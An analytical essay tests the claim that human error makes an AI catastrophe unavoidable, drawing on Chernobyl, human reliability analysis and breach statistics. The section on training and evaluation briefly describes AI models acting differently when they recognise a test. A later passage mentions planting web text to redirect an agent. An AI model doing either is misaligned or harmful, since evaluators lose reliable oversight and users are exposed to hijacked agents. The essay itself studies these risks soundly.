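# Nuclear Power and Cybersecurity as Analogies for AI Catastrophic Risk, and the Place of Human Error

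## The argument that human error makes an AI catastrophe unavoidable

People who write about catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) often draw analogies to two older fields, civilian nuclear power and cybersecurity. Engineers in both have spent decades protecting hazardous or valuable systems from mistakes, including those of their own staff, and investigators have studied the failures in detail. Some writers conclude from that record that because people make mistakes and companies are giving AI systems more and more power, someone's mistake will eventually cause a disaster.

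Versions of this argument appeared in newspapers in the autumn of 2026. In *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, an opinion piece of 24 October, Bhardwaj cited a rogue AI's hack of a government healthcare website in Australia and warned that, without care, it is "only a matter of time" before such an incident shuts down an electricity grid or a city's water supply. Ten days later, Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told *The Guardian* that "Either later this year or next year we'll see Chernobyl," as Landymore (2026) reported in *AI Godfather Says to Get Ready for a Chernobyl-Style "Blackout"*. Hinton was thinking of an AI-powered attack on an energy system that causes a massive brownout and could bring down the financial system.

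### The six premises

Neither warning explains why a mistake must get through. Filled in, the argument looks like this:

1. The people who build, configure, run and oversee AI systems will sometimes err.
2. Every safeguard depends on people somewhere.
3. In a complex system, some errors get past all the safeguards.
4. Given enough time or use, such a failure is nearly certain.
5. If the AI system has enough power, one such failure is a catastrophe.
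6. Reactors and computer networks bear this out, and AI is like them.

The conclusion is that an AI catastrophe is unavoidable, at least while people keep building and using powerful AI. Human error here means a person's action or omission that departs from what they intended or what the task required, and that could lead to harm.

This argument is reconstructed from several authors, none of whom defends all of its premises. Premise 1 comes from Hendrycks and colleagues (2023), who argue in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* that human error can cause a catastrophe even where nobody is malicious and competition is weak.

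Premise 2 comes from the philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*. They call the problem "bottlenecking". Safety measures depend on regulators, programmers, the staff who implement them and the devices that cut the power, and there is a realistic limit to how reliable any of these can be. Dietterich (2018), in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, makes the simpler point that every AI system in use has a human organisation behind it.

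Premise 3 goes back to the sociologist Charles Perrow, whose book *Normal Accidents* appeared in 1984, five years after the reactor accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Perrow used "normal accident" to mean one that arises from the structure of a complex system, when failures interact in ways nobody foresaw. He expected such accidents in complex systems that are also tightly coupled, where one part quickly affects the next and leaves little time or slack to correct a fault. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) extends this idea to AI, arguing that as AI components take on a wider role in a system, its operators understand it less and should expect more normal accidents.

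The same text contains a version of premise 4, that any system will produce normal accidents "at a large enough scale". Cappelen and colleagues go further and start from the premise that a safety failure is certain. They defend this premise against optimists who expect safeguards to keep pace with the danger. They argue that even if safeguards keep pace on average, the balance will fluctuate, and over a long enough period one fluctuation will be large enough to allow a disaster.

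In support of premise 5, Dietterich observes that more powerful technology magnifies both design errors and human failures. *Existential cybersecurity risks and AI*, a research agenda on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises the related security concern that one employee's error at a leading AI laboratory may have national consequences. "Power" in this premise includes both capability, which is what a system is able to do, and authority, which is what it has permission and access to do. A mediocre model with the controls of a power grid can directly do much more than a very capable model with no access to anything.

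Everyone who cites Chernobyl as an analogy for AI risk uses premise 6. Hendrycks and colleagues add that reactors still have accidents despite well-understood theory and heavily tested components, so AI, which has neither, should have a worse record.

Most of these authors stop short of calling a catastrophe unavoidable. Dietterich asks whether the consequences are inevitable, and turns to research on how nuclear plants, aircraft carriers and power grids avoid accidents. Hinton sees "a significant chance" that AI could exterminate humanity, but he also said that people could still do a lot to prevent it, in an interview that Kennedy (2026) recounts in *'Godfather' of artificial intelligence warns an AI 'Chernobyl' is coming*. Cappelen and colleagues are the most pessimistic of the group, but they draw a different conclusion from their premises, that a safety measure that postpones the first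 failure may make it worse because the AI will be more powerful by then. They present this as a puzzle for others to solve.

The argument is weakest in the step from premise 4 to premise 5. Few would deny that people make mistakes, or that over many years some mistake will get past the safeguards of some AI system. A catastrophe also requires that the system have the capability and authority to do enormous harm, and that nobody be able to stop the harm once it starts, so a catastrophe is not nearly certain just because it is nearly certain that some mistake will get through.

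### How a reactor makes heat, and why it stays hot

A reactor makes heat by splitting atoms, usually uranium. When a uranium nucleus absorbs a neutron, it can split and release heat and two or three new neutrons. These can split more nuclei in a chain reaction. Control rods absorb neutrons to keep the reaction steady. Water or another coolant carries the heat away to make steam, which drives a turbine that generates electricity. In *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, Yudkowsky and Soares, who argue that superhuman AI would kill everyone, emphasize the narrow margin, about 0.65 percent, between a reaction that yields useful power and one that explodes.

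Pushing the control rods in stops the chain reaction within seconds, but the radioactive fragments of the split atoms keep giving off heat as they decay. This heat is roughly 6 or 7 percent of full power just after shutdown and less than 1 percent a day later. In a large reactor, even 1 percent is about 30 megawatts, so water has to keep flowing to cool the fuel. In most designs, that requires electric pumps. If cooling fails for long enough, the fuel overheats and melts, which is called a meltdown. Most power reactors stand inside a containment building, a sealed shell of steel and thick concrete designed to hold in radioactive material if everything inside fails.

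In April 1986, a test related to removing a reactor's heat after shutdown destroyed the fourth reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine. According to university lecture slides titled *nuclear reactors*, the plant's backup generators needed about a minute to start if it lost outside power, and the engineers wanted to know whether the turbine could drive the pumps in the meantime as it spun down. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, a poorly prepared night shift mishandled the test, and the explosions that followed spread radioactive particles over large parts of Europe. The reactor had no full containment building, unlike the one at Three Mile Island, where the building kept in nearly all of the radioactive material when part of the core melted in March 1979.

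*A Comprehensive Review of Human Error in Risk-Informed Decision Making* (2025) cites both accidents as examples of human error. It attributes Three Mile Island to operator error together with unclear signals on the control panel, and Chernobyl to operators who broke safety protocols and misjudged the reactor's stability. Perrow, the theorist behind premise 3, read Chernobyl differently. According to *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), he concluded in the 1999 edition of his book that it involved serious managerial failures and was not an inevitable consequence of the technology. His reading makes Chernobyl, which Hinton and others invoke, a poor example of an unavoidable accident.

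### Vulnerabilities and breaches

In cybersecurity, a vulnerability is a flaw in code, settings or staff practices that could let someone do what the owner never meant to allow. A breach occurs when someone gets at data or controls without permission, which can be years after the vulnerability first appeared. An unnoticed programming mistake does no damage until an intruder finds it. It is a typical latent condition, meaning a weakness that earlier design or management decisions leave in a system and that is harmless until something else goes wrong. Software makers issue corrections, called patches, when they learn of a vulnerability. A patch protects only the machines that have received it, so someone has to make sure it is installed, if only by leaving automatic updates on.

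### How developers train and test AI models

Programmers write ordinary software line by line, and when it goes wrong they can look for the faulty line. An AI model of the kind behind today's chatbots is a very large collection of numbers that nobody wrote. Developers choose the data and a way of scoring the model's output, and a training program then repeatedly adjusts the numbers to improve the scores. Developers can explain only part of the behaviour that results.

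Human error enters AI systems through the data, the scoring and the training code. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a case at OpenAI, where researchers were training a model to give helpful, uplifting responses. While tidying up the code, somebody flipped the sign of the reward, the number used to determine which outputs training favours. Training then favoured the outputs it should have discouraged. Nobody stopped the run, and overnight the model began to produce hateful and sexually explicit text. This was a crude case of misalignment, a gap between what an AI system tries to do and what its developers intended.

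An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser or a command line. A person can usually notice a chatbot's wrong answer before acting on it, but an agent may have already acted on its mistake, for example by deleting files, before anyone notices.

Before releasing a model, developers run evaluations to find out whether it can do things such as break into computers or help make a biological weapon, and how it behaves when it has a chance to cheat or disobey. They normally test agents in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to be closed off from other systems. Evaluations cover only situations that the testers thought of. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that Hendrycks directs, also warns that a model that can recognise a test might behave differently in it, much as Volkswagen's cars ran cleaner during emissions tests than on the road.

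### Accidents, misuse and attacks

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) defines an accident as harm through unintentional failure, where the developers meant well and followed reasonable safety practices. The argument from human error has to count harm from sloppy practices too. Misuse is harm that a person intends and uses AI to cause, as when a criminal has a chatbot write malicious software. In a deliberate attack, the AI system is the target. For example, a thief might copy a model, or someone might plant text on a web page to redirect any agent that reads it. One chain of events can include all three: an engineer leaves a server open by mistake, an intruder steals the model on it, and the intruder's customer uses the model for fraud.

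The difference affects what the older fields can be evidence for. In most reactor accidents, people and equipment failed even though everyone present wanted them to work. Breaches usually involve an adversary who looks for errors, so a company can lose its data within days because of a mistake that might go unnoticed in a power station for decades. Hinton's blackout is ambiguous on this point because, in Landymore's report, the AI could be acting alone or for people with bad intentions.

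*The AI Risk Spectrum* treats misalignment as a separate category, for AI systems that knowingly act against their developers' intent. Often a mistake in training or oversight would be one of the causes, and the argument covers those cases. But a model could also turn out misaligned even if everyone had followed the best known procedure. That would be a catastrophe risk without human error in the sense of premise 1, and reducing error would not lower it.

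Writers also set very different thresholds for calling an accident a catastrophe. Cappelen and colleagues count as a failure any event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths. Three Mile Island falls far short of that, and whether Chernobyl meets it depends on which estimate of later cancer deaths one accepts. Hinton's brownout might also fall short, since he said himself that "we could recover from it". Others reserve the word for human extinction, or for losses from which no society could recover. Premise 5 is easy to grant if the threshold is low, but the conclusion then amounts to a forecast of a terrible industrial accident, and the world has already had several of those. Neither nuclear power nor cybersecurity offers an example that meets the extinction threshold.

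### Nuclear power and nuclear weapons

The other common comparison is with the atomic bomb. In *AI and the A-bomb*, Klyman and Piliero (2024) trace how this comparison took hold after the release of ChatGPT in 2022, when leading scientists signed a statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Proposals from that period often do not distinguish between nuclear weapons and nuclear power. António Guterres, the United Nations secretary-general, wanted an AI equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites to check that states are not diverting material to weapons. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, suggested a counterpart to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees American power plants.

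Comparisons with weapons mainly concern arms races, deterrence and the spread of a technology, which all depend on government decisions. Human error also matters there, mainly through false alarms and misread signals. The Center for AI Safety recounts that in 1962 the captain of a Soviet submarine near Cuba mistakenly believed that war had begun and wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo. Another officer, Vasily Arkhipov, stopped him from acting on this mistake by vetoing the launch.

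The argument from human error needs the comparison with civilian nuclear power, because it concerns ordinary staff running a hazardous machine for years. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) also uses this comparison, and calls nuclear energy the most direct parallel to advanced AI among the industries it examines. The paper accepts critics' point that nuclear weapons involve centralised control, clear physical constraints and discrete catastrophic events, none of which fits AI, but argues that this objection does not apply to civilian power. It also concedes that the sources and likelihood of an AI catastrophe can seem less clear than those of a reactor accident.

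One difference remains when AI is compared with power stations. Klyman and Piliero point out that a country can run reactors without enriching uranium to bomb grade or separating plutonium, so there is a fairly clear line between peaceful and military use. They find no such line in AI, because a system that helps chemists synthesise new drugs could also help a terrorist make a nerve agent. An AI developer therefore has to guard against both accidents and misuse in the same model, whereas a reactor operator can plan for accidents and leave it to others to prevent weapons-making.

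## What human error is and how often it happens

The argument from human error starts from the premise that people sometimes err, which nobody disputes. How much that premise can support depends partly on what counts as an error and how often errors happen. The word "error" covers everything from flipping the wrong switch to deciding to ignore a safety rule, and how often people err depends heavily on the conditions they work in.

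### Slips, lapses, mistakes and violations

Many safety engineers use the categories that the British psychologist James Reason set out in *Human Error* (1990). In a slip, a person has a sound plan but fails to carry it out because their attention fails. In a lapse, the plan is also sound, but their memory fails. In a mistake, the person carries out the plan as intended, but the plan is wrong. A violation is a deliberate departure from a rule or an accepted practice.

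| Class | What goes wrong | In a reactor | In software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | The person does something other than what they meant to do | An operator reaches for one pump's switch and turns off the pump next to it | An engineer types an extra zero and shuts down ten times too many servers |
| Lapse | The person forgets a step | A technician closes a valve for a test and forgets to reopen it | A programmer forgets to remove a test password before release |
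| Mistake | The person does what they meant to do, but the plan is wrong | An operator infers from a misleading gauge that there is too much cooling water, and cuts the flow | A team picks an encryption method that it wrongly believes to be secure |
| Violation | The person knowingly breaks a rule | A crew changes a test procedure without the required approval | A developer skips a mandatory review to meet a deadline |

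Reason distinguished violations from errors because a person who commits a violation means to break the rule. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Human Performance Improvement Handbook* (2009) makes the same distinction. The argument about AI has to include both, since deliberately skipping a check can lead to disaster just as easily as forgetting it. Unlike saboteurs, most people who skip a check don't want an accident.

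The classes call for different remedies. More training will do little for an operator who knows which pump to stop but grabs the wrong switch, though moving the switches apart might help. Training could help with a mistake, but it won't stop a developer who understands the review rule from ignoring it when a manager rewards people for doing so.

Reason also distinguished errors by when they do their damage. An active error has an immediate effect and is usually made by the person at the controls. Latent conditions come from people further away, such as designers and managers, and any of the four classes of error can produce one. For example, a draughtsman's slip can remain in a power station for twenty years. Active failures themselves result from "error-producing conditions" at different levels of the system, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Understanding models of error and how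 they apply in clinical practice*. Reason pictured a system's defences as slices of Swiss cheese, where an accident happens when the holes line up. He developed this model over about ten years under the direct influence of John Wreathall, a nuclear engineer, according to Larouzee's *Good and bad reasons* (2020).

According to AHRQ PSNet, a US government website on patient safety, Reason's studies of accidents found that isolated errors almost never cause catastrophic failures, and that most accidents involve several smaller errors in a system with serious underlying flaws. This pattern differs from the one in Bhardwaj's headline, which described AI companies as "one big mistake away from catastrophe". Reason's finding is still compatible with the argument's third premise, that some errors get past all the safeguards, but it means people have more than one chance to prevent an accident.

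### Putting numbers on error

Nuclear engineers use human reliability analysis to estimate how often people will err. The method grew out of work on nuclear weapons, as Boring recounts in *Fifty Years of THERP and Human Reliability Analysis* (2012). In the 1960s, Alan Swain and his colleagues at Sandia, an American weapons laboratory, collected data on human performance, mainly to make weapons assembly more reliable. Swain presented his Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP) in 1962. He and H. E. Guttmann published the full version for power stations in 1983, in Sandia National Laboratories' *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications*. After Three Mile Island, THERP became central to American reactor regulation.

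An analyst using THERP breaks a task into small steps, such as reading a gauge or closing a valve, and looks up a basic error probability for each. The analyst adjusts these probabilities for the working conditions, allows for the chance that someone notices an error in time, and combines the results in a tree of possible outcomes.

THERP also has a rule for people who check each other's work. Suppose a technician leaves a valve in the wrong position once in 100 times, and a colleague who inspects it misses the error once in 100 times. If the two are independent, both fail once in 10,000 times. But a colleague who trusts the technician may barely look. For what Swain and Guttmann called high dependence, the analyst replaces the checker's error probability *N* with (1 + *N*)/2, which here is 0.505. Both people then fail about once in 200 times, so the inspection halves the risk instead of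 cutting it a hundredfold.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also has a simpler method derived from THERP, called SPAR-H, whose manual dates from 2005. As Boring and Blackman explain, SPAR-H has one standard error rate for tasks that require thought and another for actions, and the analyst multiplies the relevant rate by factors for eight conditions. These include stress, the time available, training and the quality of written procedures.

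Take an operator who has to close a valve. The manual's standard rate for an action is 0.001, or one failure in 1,000 attempts. For extreme stress, the analyst multiplies by 5. If there is only just enough time to do the job, the analyst multiplies by another 10:

0.001 × 5 × 10 = 0.05

The same person doing the same task is now expected to fail once in 20 attempts. With ordinary stress and at least five times as much time as the task needs, the time factor is 0.1, and the expected rate drops to one failure in 10,000 attempts. The estimated failure rate is therefore 500 times higher in the bad conditions than in the good ones.

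If the instruments are also misleading, the manual adds a factor of 50. The product is then 2.5, which cannot be a probability. For cases with three or more adverse conditions, the manual therefore gives a correction, in which *b* is the standard rate and *F* is the product of the factors:

*P* = *bF* / (*b*(*F* − 1) + 1)

With *b* = 0.001 and *F* = 2,500, the probability of failure is about 0.71. Replacing the operator after such a failure would achieve almost nothing.

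These figures look more precise than they are. Serious events at power stations are rare, so analysts have often had to rely on expert judgement, as Boring acknowledges. They also disagree about which factors to include. Boring mentions methods with from one to 50 factors, and the NRC's later method, IDHEAS-ECA, has 20.

The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission supported an international blind test of human reliability analysis methods and published the lessons in 2014. Thirteen teams of analysts predicted how 14 real crews would handle emergencies in a full-scale control-room simulator in Halden, Norway. The crews did not know the scenarios in advance, and the staff who assessed them had not seen the predictions. *Model, Method, and Data Issues in Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)* reports that the spread between calculated and experimental results was close to "three digits", or nearly a factor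 of 1,000, and that the level of analysis depended largely on the analysts' knowledge and experience.

Some of that gap may be due to the small number of crews. Even if all 14 crews succeed at a task, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 19 percent (at the usual 95 percent confidence level), so the test could not have confirmed a predicted rate of one in 1,000. I therefore put more weight on the direction of the factors than on their exact size.

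The factors also describe trained control-room staff who follow written procedures, so we shouldn't expect the same standard rate for an engineer who sets an AI agent's permissions. Stress and short deadlines presumably affect that engineer too.

### The claim that people cause 80 percent of accidents

Writers on safety often say that human error causes about 80 percent of accidents. The U.S. Department of Energy handbook gives this figure for "events", meaning unwanted changes in a facility that exceed some threshold of significance, and attributes the other 20 percent to equipment failures. It adds that the share due to human error is closer to 90 percent in some industries. The handbook cites one page from Perrow's book and one from Reason's for these figures.

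The same passage also divides up the human share, though people quote this split less often. About 70 percent of that share stems from latent weaknesses in the organisation, and only about 30 percent from the individual worker who touches the equipment. Individual workers therefore account for about 24 percent of all events (0.8 × 0.3), only slightly more than equipment failures.

The handbook also reports that a study for the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) found human error in 79 percent of events. The numbers in the original, *Review of Findings for Human Performance Contribution to Risk in Operating Events* (2002), work out to 77 percent. Researchers at a government laboratory in Idaho reviewed 48 risky events at American reactors, mostly from 1992 to 1997, and set aside 11 in which no human action was a direct root cause, leaving 37. In those 37 events they counted 270 errors,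 about seven per event, and latent errors outnumbered active ones by four to one. Errors in design and design changes appeared in 81 percent of the events, and errors in operations in 54 percent. In 41 percent, the plant had failed to respond to a bad trend, an industry notice or a design problem.

All of these percentages depend on where the investigator stops asking why. Suppose a cooling pump fails because a bearing has seized. An investigator who stops there will record an equipment failure. An investigator who asks why the bearing seized may find that a technician did not grease it, and record an individual error. Asking why again may show that managers had cut greasing from the maintenance schedule, which makes it an organisational failure. People design, build and maintain every pump, so an investigator who keeps asking could attribute 100 percent of pump failures to people.

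The percentage also excludes the ways staff reduced risk. The Idaho researchers chose not to count these, but they noted that the operating crews had brought every event in the study to a safe end.

Accidents can be rare even when human error causes most of them. According to EPRI, a research institute of the electricity industry, NRC data show that significant events fell from 2.38 per American reactor per year in 1985 to 0.03 in 1999. The Department of Energy's handbook attributes three in four significant events in the last five years of that period to human error. The rate of events fell by a factor of about 80 even though people were no less fallible in 1999 than in 1985. EPRI credits programmes to reduce human error, but its figures can't separate the programmes' effect from that of better equipment or stricter regulation.

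### Hindsight and blame

Once people know how something turned out, they tend to think it was more predictable than it was. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this hindsight bias in 1975 with descriptions of little-known historical events, including a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Participants who were told the outcome rated it more likely than participants who were not, even when he asked them to answer as if they didn't know. Accident investigators know the outcome, so a choice that looked routine at the time can strike them as reckless.

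In *The Field Guide to Understanding Human Error*, the safety researcher Sidney Dekker argues that people usually do what makes sense to them given their goals, their knowledge and the demands on their attention. An investigator who finds an error should therefore go on to work out why the action seemed reasonable. The Department of Energy adopted much the same view in its handbook, which describes human error as "the effect or symptom of deeper trouble in the system".

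Critics reply that this can excuse real negligence. If an operator's error is a symptom of bad management, then a manager who ignored a warning can blame the budget, and whoever set the budget can blame the market. Nobody is then held responsible, even though some people knowingly endanger others to save time.

The handbook recommends a "just culture", in which managers do not blame people for honest errors but do censure those who wilfully break the rules. A common way to tell the two apart is to ask whether a colleague with similar training would have done the same in that situation (the substitution test). If so, punishing the individual is unlikely to prevent a repeat. The test works less well where a whole crew has got used to skipping a check, because everyone passes it even though skipping the check is negligent. Much of that negligence then belongs to the managers who let the habit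 form.

Dekker's view weakens the inference from "someone will err" to "nothing can be done", because tools, procedures and deadlines are easier to change than human nature. It doesn't refute the premise that people will err.

### Chernobyl's two official explanations

The first explanation of an accident often changes, as AI developers' explanations of incidents in 2026 did. Chernobyl is the best-documented case. In August 1986, four months after the explosion, Soviet experts presented a report at a meeting in Vienna, the USSR State Committee on the Utilization of Atomic Energy's *The Accident at the Chernobyl' Nuclear Power Plant and Its Consequences* (1986). It attributed the accident to an unlikely combination of rule violations by the staff. An advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) found this explanation plausible and emphasized it in the IAEA's *Summary Report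 on the Post-accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986), usually known as INSAG-1.

Six years later the same group revised its account in IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), or INSAG-7. Two Soviet committees had by then described faults in the reactor that the experts had not disclosed in Vienna. The main ones were these:

1. **Steam increased the power.** In this type of reactor, the RBMK, blocks of graphite slow the neutrons down so that they split uranium more easily, while the cooling water mainly absorbs neutrons. When water turned to steam, it absorbed fewer of them, so the reaction sped up and boiled more water. In most other power reactors the water itself slows the neutrons, and boiling weakens the reaction. The RBMK's design documents stated that its steam effect was negative. That was true of fresh fuel, but as the fuel burned, the designers allowed the removal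 of extra absorbers, and the effect became strongly positive.
2. **The control rods could briefly do the opposite of their job.** Each rod had a length of graphite below its absorbing part. When a rod was all the way out, the graphite sat in the middle of the core with 1.25 metres of water beneath it. As the rod came down, the graphite pushed this water out of the way, and the reaction in the bottom of the core sped up before the absorber arrived.
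3. **The rods were slow.** They needed 18 seconds to go all the way in.
4. **The operators could not easily see how close they were to danger.** Safety depended on keeping the equivalent of at least 15 rods in the core, because the steam effect grew as more rods came out. The computer that worked out this margin stood about 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes to do so.

All four affected the test of 26 April. The crew had run the reactor at half power for about 11 hours, and soon after midnight the power collapsed to 30 megawatts of heat, about 1 percent of full power. Xenon, a by-product that absorbs neutrons, was building up in the core. The crew pulled out nearly all the rods to compensate, but reached only 200 megawatts instead of the 700 in the test plan, and started the test anyway. As the turbine ran down, the pumps it was powering slowed and more of the water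 turned to steam. When the emergency shutdown then sent the rods back in, they probably gave the reaction the decisive boost. The advisory group conceded that nobody may ever know for certain what started the power surge.

The group also went back over the violations it had listed in 1986.

| Charge against the operators in 1986 | The group's view in 1992 |
|---|---|
| They ran the reactor below 700 megawatts, which the rules forbade | No such rule existed, though one should have |
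| They switched off the emergency cooling system | The chief engineer had approved this, and it did not affect the accident, but leaving it off for so long showed a poor attitude to safety |
| They blocked an automatic shutdown linked to the turbines | Procedures required this at low power, and an automatic shutdown might have destroyed the reactor sooner |
| They disabled the shutdown for low water in the steam drums | They did not |
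| They let the rod margin fall below the minimum | They did, but they probably did not know its value at the time or understand its effect on the reactor's stability |

Several of these charges do not describe human error in the sense of premise 1, because no rule required the operators to act differently. The 700-megawatt limit is an example of hindsight. It was obviously sensible once the reactor had exploded, and Soviet experts in Vienna spoke of it as if it had been in force before the accident.

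In its second investigation, the group still partly blamed the operators. When the crew could not reach the planned power, they changed the test on the spot instead of stopping, which the group called most reprehensible. It also judged that the position of the rods would have compromised the emergency shutdown even if their design had been sound. The group blamed a deficient "safety culture", its own term for the attitudes and practices that put safety first, among Soviet designers and regulators as well as at the plant.

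Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer who supervised the test and later went to prison for it, thought even this was unfair. In *Nuclear Engineering International*, he disputed the group's claim that the crew's high flow of cooling water had brought the water entering the core close to boiling. He had an obvious interest in the matter, but he had been right about some of the earlier charges. The April 2026 version of the World Nuclear Association's *Chernobyl Accident 1986* attributes the accident to both a flawed design and inadequately trained staff.

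Shifting blame from the operators to the reactor's design still leaves human error as a cause, because people designed the reactor. Much of the error then lies years earlier, when engineers could have corrected it without hurry. Staff at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania discovered the fault in the control rods in 1983. The chief design engineer told the other RBMK plants about it and promised design changes, but made none. He also recommended limits on pulling the rods all the way out, which the plants never adopted.

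## Whether people are the weakest link in security

Security specialists have argued about how much to blame computer users, much as investigators argued about Chernobyl's operators. Some blame the employee who clicked on the wrong link, and others blame whoever built a system that one click could defeat. Their disagreement matters for premise 2, that every safeguard depends on people somewhere, because safeguards can differ greatly in how much they depend on people.

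### The saying and an early reply

Kevin Mitnick, a hacker who had spent nearly five years in jail, told a US Senate panel in 2000 that he rarely needed a technical attack because he could usually trick somebody over the phone. He said companies were wasting money on firewalls and encryption, since "none of these measures address the weakest link in the security chain".

The cryptographer Bruce Schneier used the same phrase that year in his book *Secrets and Lies*. In the chapter *The Human Factor*, he imagines a computer system with flawless hardware, software and networking. The system still has to interact with users, which he calls the biggest security risk of all. He used to tell clients that he could secure their data more or less perfectly and that only the people would be a problem. By the time he wrote the book, he was telling them that the networks were "lousy" and the people were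 "abysmal".

Adams and Sasse had already answered this view of users in *Users Are Not the Enemy* (1999). They collected 139 questionnaires, about half of them from a technology company, and interviewed 30 people there and at a construction firm. Many people who broke the password rules had a practical reason. One employee wrote his password down because his employer made him change it every month. Others satisfied the rule by going from "name1" to "name2" to "name3", but they couldn't remember which one was current, so they wrote those down too. The technology company required individual passwords for group work, which staff thought made no sense.

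Adams and Sasse report that half of the respondents wrote passwords down. The other half left the question blank, so the true share could be anywhere from half to all. In Reason's terms, most of these people committed violations, but some made mistakes. One man thought his wife's maiden name was a safe password because a stranger would never guess it. Nobody had told him that attackers use programs that try names and dictionary words. Staff at the construction firm, who could see that security was poor and the threats were real, took exemplary care of their own passwords.

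### What makes a link the weakest

A weakest link is a part whose failure alone defeats the protection of the whole. Whether a person is one depends on how the parts fit together. Suppose an intruder can steal a company's customer records in any of three ways, by fooling an employee, breaking into the web server or bribing a contractor. Over a year, the defences against these hold with probabilities of 0.90, 0.98 and 0.99. The records stay safe only if all three hold. Engineers call this a series system, and if the defences fail independently, its reliability is the product:

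0.90 × 0.98 × 0.99 ≈ 0.87

The company as a whole is slightly less reliable than the employee, its weakest part. Perfecting the server and the contractor would raise overall reliability only to 0.90, while making the employee as reliable as the contractor would raise it to 0.96. The saying is therefore true of this company, which should improve the employee's reliability first.

Now suppose the company rebuilds its system so that an intruder has to defeat all three defences to reach the records. The chance of a theft falls to 0.10 × 0.02 × 0.01, or one in 50,000. Intruders fool the employee just as often as before, but the employee is no longer a weakest link because the other two defences act as backups.

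That figure also assumes independence. It would be far too optimistic if there were a common-cause failure, meaning a single event or flaw that defeats several safeguards at once, such as an administrator's password that opens everything. People can also weaken a backup by relying on it. *Redundancy and Reliability* (Cheng, 2005) used a mathematical model to show that assigning more people to the same task can make it less reliable, because each leaves the effort to the others. The inspector who trusts the technician and barely looks at the valve does much the same thing.

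The economist Hal Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, distinguished cases in which a group's protection depends on its members' smallest effort, their largest effort or the sum. He illustrated them with the walls of a city. If each family builds one stretch of the wall, attackers will climb over the lowest stretch. If each family builds a complete wall of its own, only the highest wall matters. If they all work on the same wall together, their efforts add up. Here is what happens with three families that put in 8, 5 and 2 units of effort:

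| Protection depends on | Efforts of 8, 5 and 2 | The third family stops working | A fourth family joins with an effort of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The smallest effort (weakest link) | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| The largest effort (best shot) | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| The sum (total effort) | 15 | 13 | 16 |

The lazy fourth family strengthens the shared wall a little but halves the protection from the divided one. Varian derives a general version for groups whose members differ in how hard they find it to take care. As such a group grows, it becomes more reliable if efforts add up and less reliable if only the smallest effort counts, because a larger group is more likely to include someone who finds care very hard. People in his model also choose how hard to work, and in a weakest-link group nobody gains by being more careful than the least motivated member, so the others ease off to that person's level.

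### What the breach statistics count

The telecommunications company Verizon publishes a widely quoted annual study of data breaches. Its *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches from November 2024 to October 2025 and found a "human element" in 62 percent of them. The figure was 60 percent a year earlier, and Verizon considers the difference too small to be worth much analysis.

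The category covers breaches that depended on somebody in the organisation unintentionally playing a part, for example by answering a phone call, clicking on an email or visiting a website. Verizon's *2025 Data Breach Investigations Report* contrasts these with fully automated attacks. The 2025 breakdown, as reproduced by the security company DomainTools, puts the abuse of passwords and other credentials at 32 percent, social engineering at 23 percent, errors at 14 percent and interaction with malicious software at 7 percent. These overlap, since an attacker may trick someone into revealing a password and then use it. "Errors" here means unprompted mistakes, such as sending records to the wrong person. In most of the other cases, an attacker was trying to cause a mistake or exploit an earlier one.

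The total depends on what Verizon counts. In 2024, SANS's *Tackling Modern Human Risks in Cybersecurity* quoted that year's figure as 68 percent. Verizon later revised it to 61 percent after deciding that some automated thefts followed by a ransom demand did not belong in the category. That correction was more than three times as large as the rise from 2025 to 2026.

The figure also leaves out a lot of human error. Attackers now get in most often by exploiting software vulnerabilities, which came first in 31 percent of the breaches whose entry point Verizon analysed. Phishing, which uses deceptive messages to get people to reveal a password or open a harmful file, came first in 16 percent, and stolen credentials in 13 percent. Verizon does not count an automated attack through a vulnerability as involving a human element, but a programmer's mistake created the vulnerability, and often somebody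 failed to install the patch. In 2025, organisations fully fixed only 26 percent of the vulnerabilities in their systems that were on a US government list of those known to be under attack, down from 38 percent the year before. The drop does not necessarily mean that staff became more careless, since the typical organisation had 16 of these vulnerabilities to deal with, up from 11.

The 62 percent figure has the same weakness as the claim that people cause 80 percent of accidents, because both depend on where the analyst stops tracing causes. It also counts only failures, so it leaves out cases where an employee gives away a password that turns out to be useless to the thief. We would need to know how often that happens to judge whether employees are the weakest link.

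### Two large tests of phishing training

Many companies train their staff to spot phishing by sending them fake phishing emails and showing anyone who falls for one a page explaining what they missed. Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021), in *Phishing in Organizations*, tested this on 14,733 employees of a large company with businesses in logistics, finance, transport and IT. Over 15 months, the company sent each employee eight fake phishing emails. It randomly assigned employees to see a short warning above these emails, a detailed warning or none. Half would also get the training page if they fell for an email.

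About 32 percent of the employees clicked at least once, and 25 percent then did something dangerous, such as entering a password. Of the 4,729 who clicked, 69 percent did so only once in 15 months, so the company could not have solved the problem by finding and removing its most gullible staff.

The training backfired. Employees in the training group took 2,730 dangerous actions, 27 percent more than the 2,155 in the group without it. One possible reason is that the training page made people feel safe, as 43 percent of those who remembered it agreed in a questionnaire. Only 151 people completed the questionnaire, so this is weak evidence. Nobody had to read the page, so the experiment did not test compulsory training.

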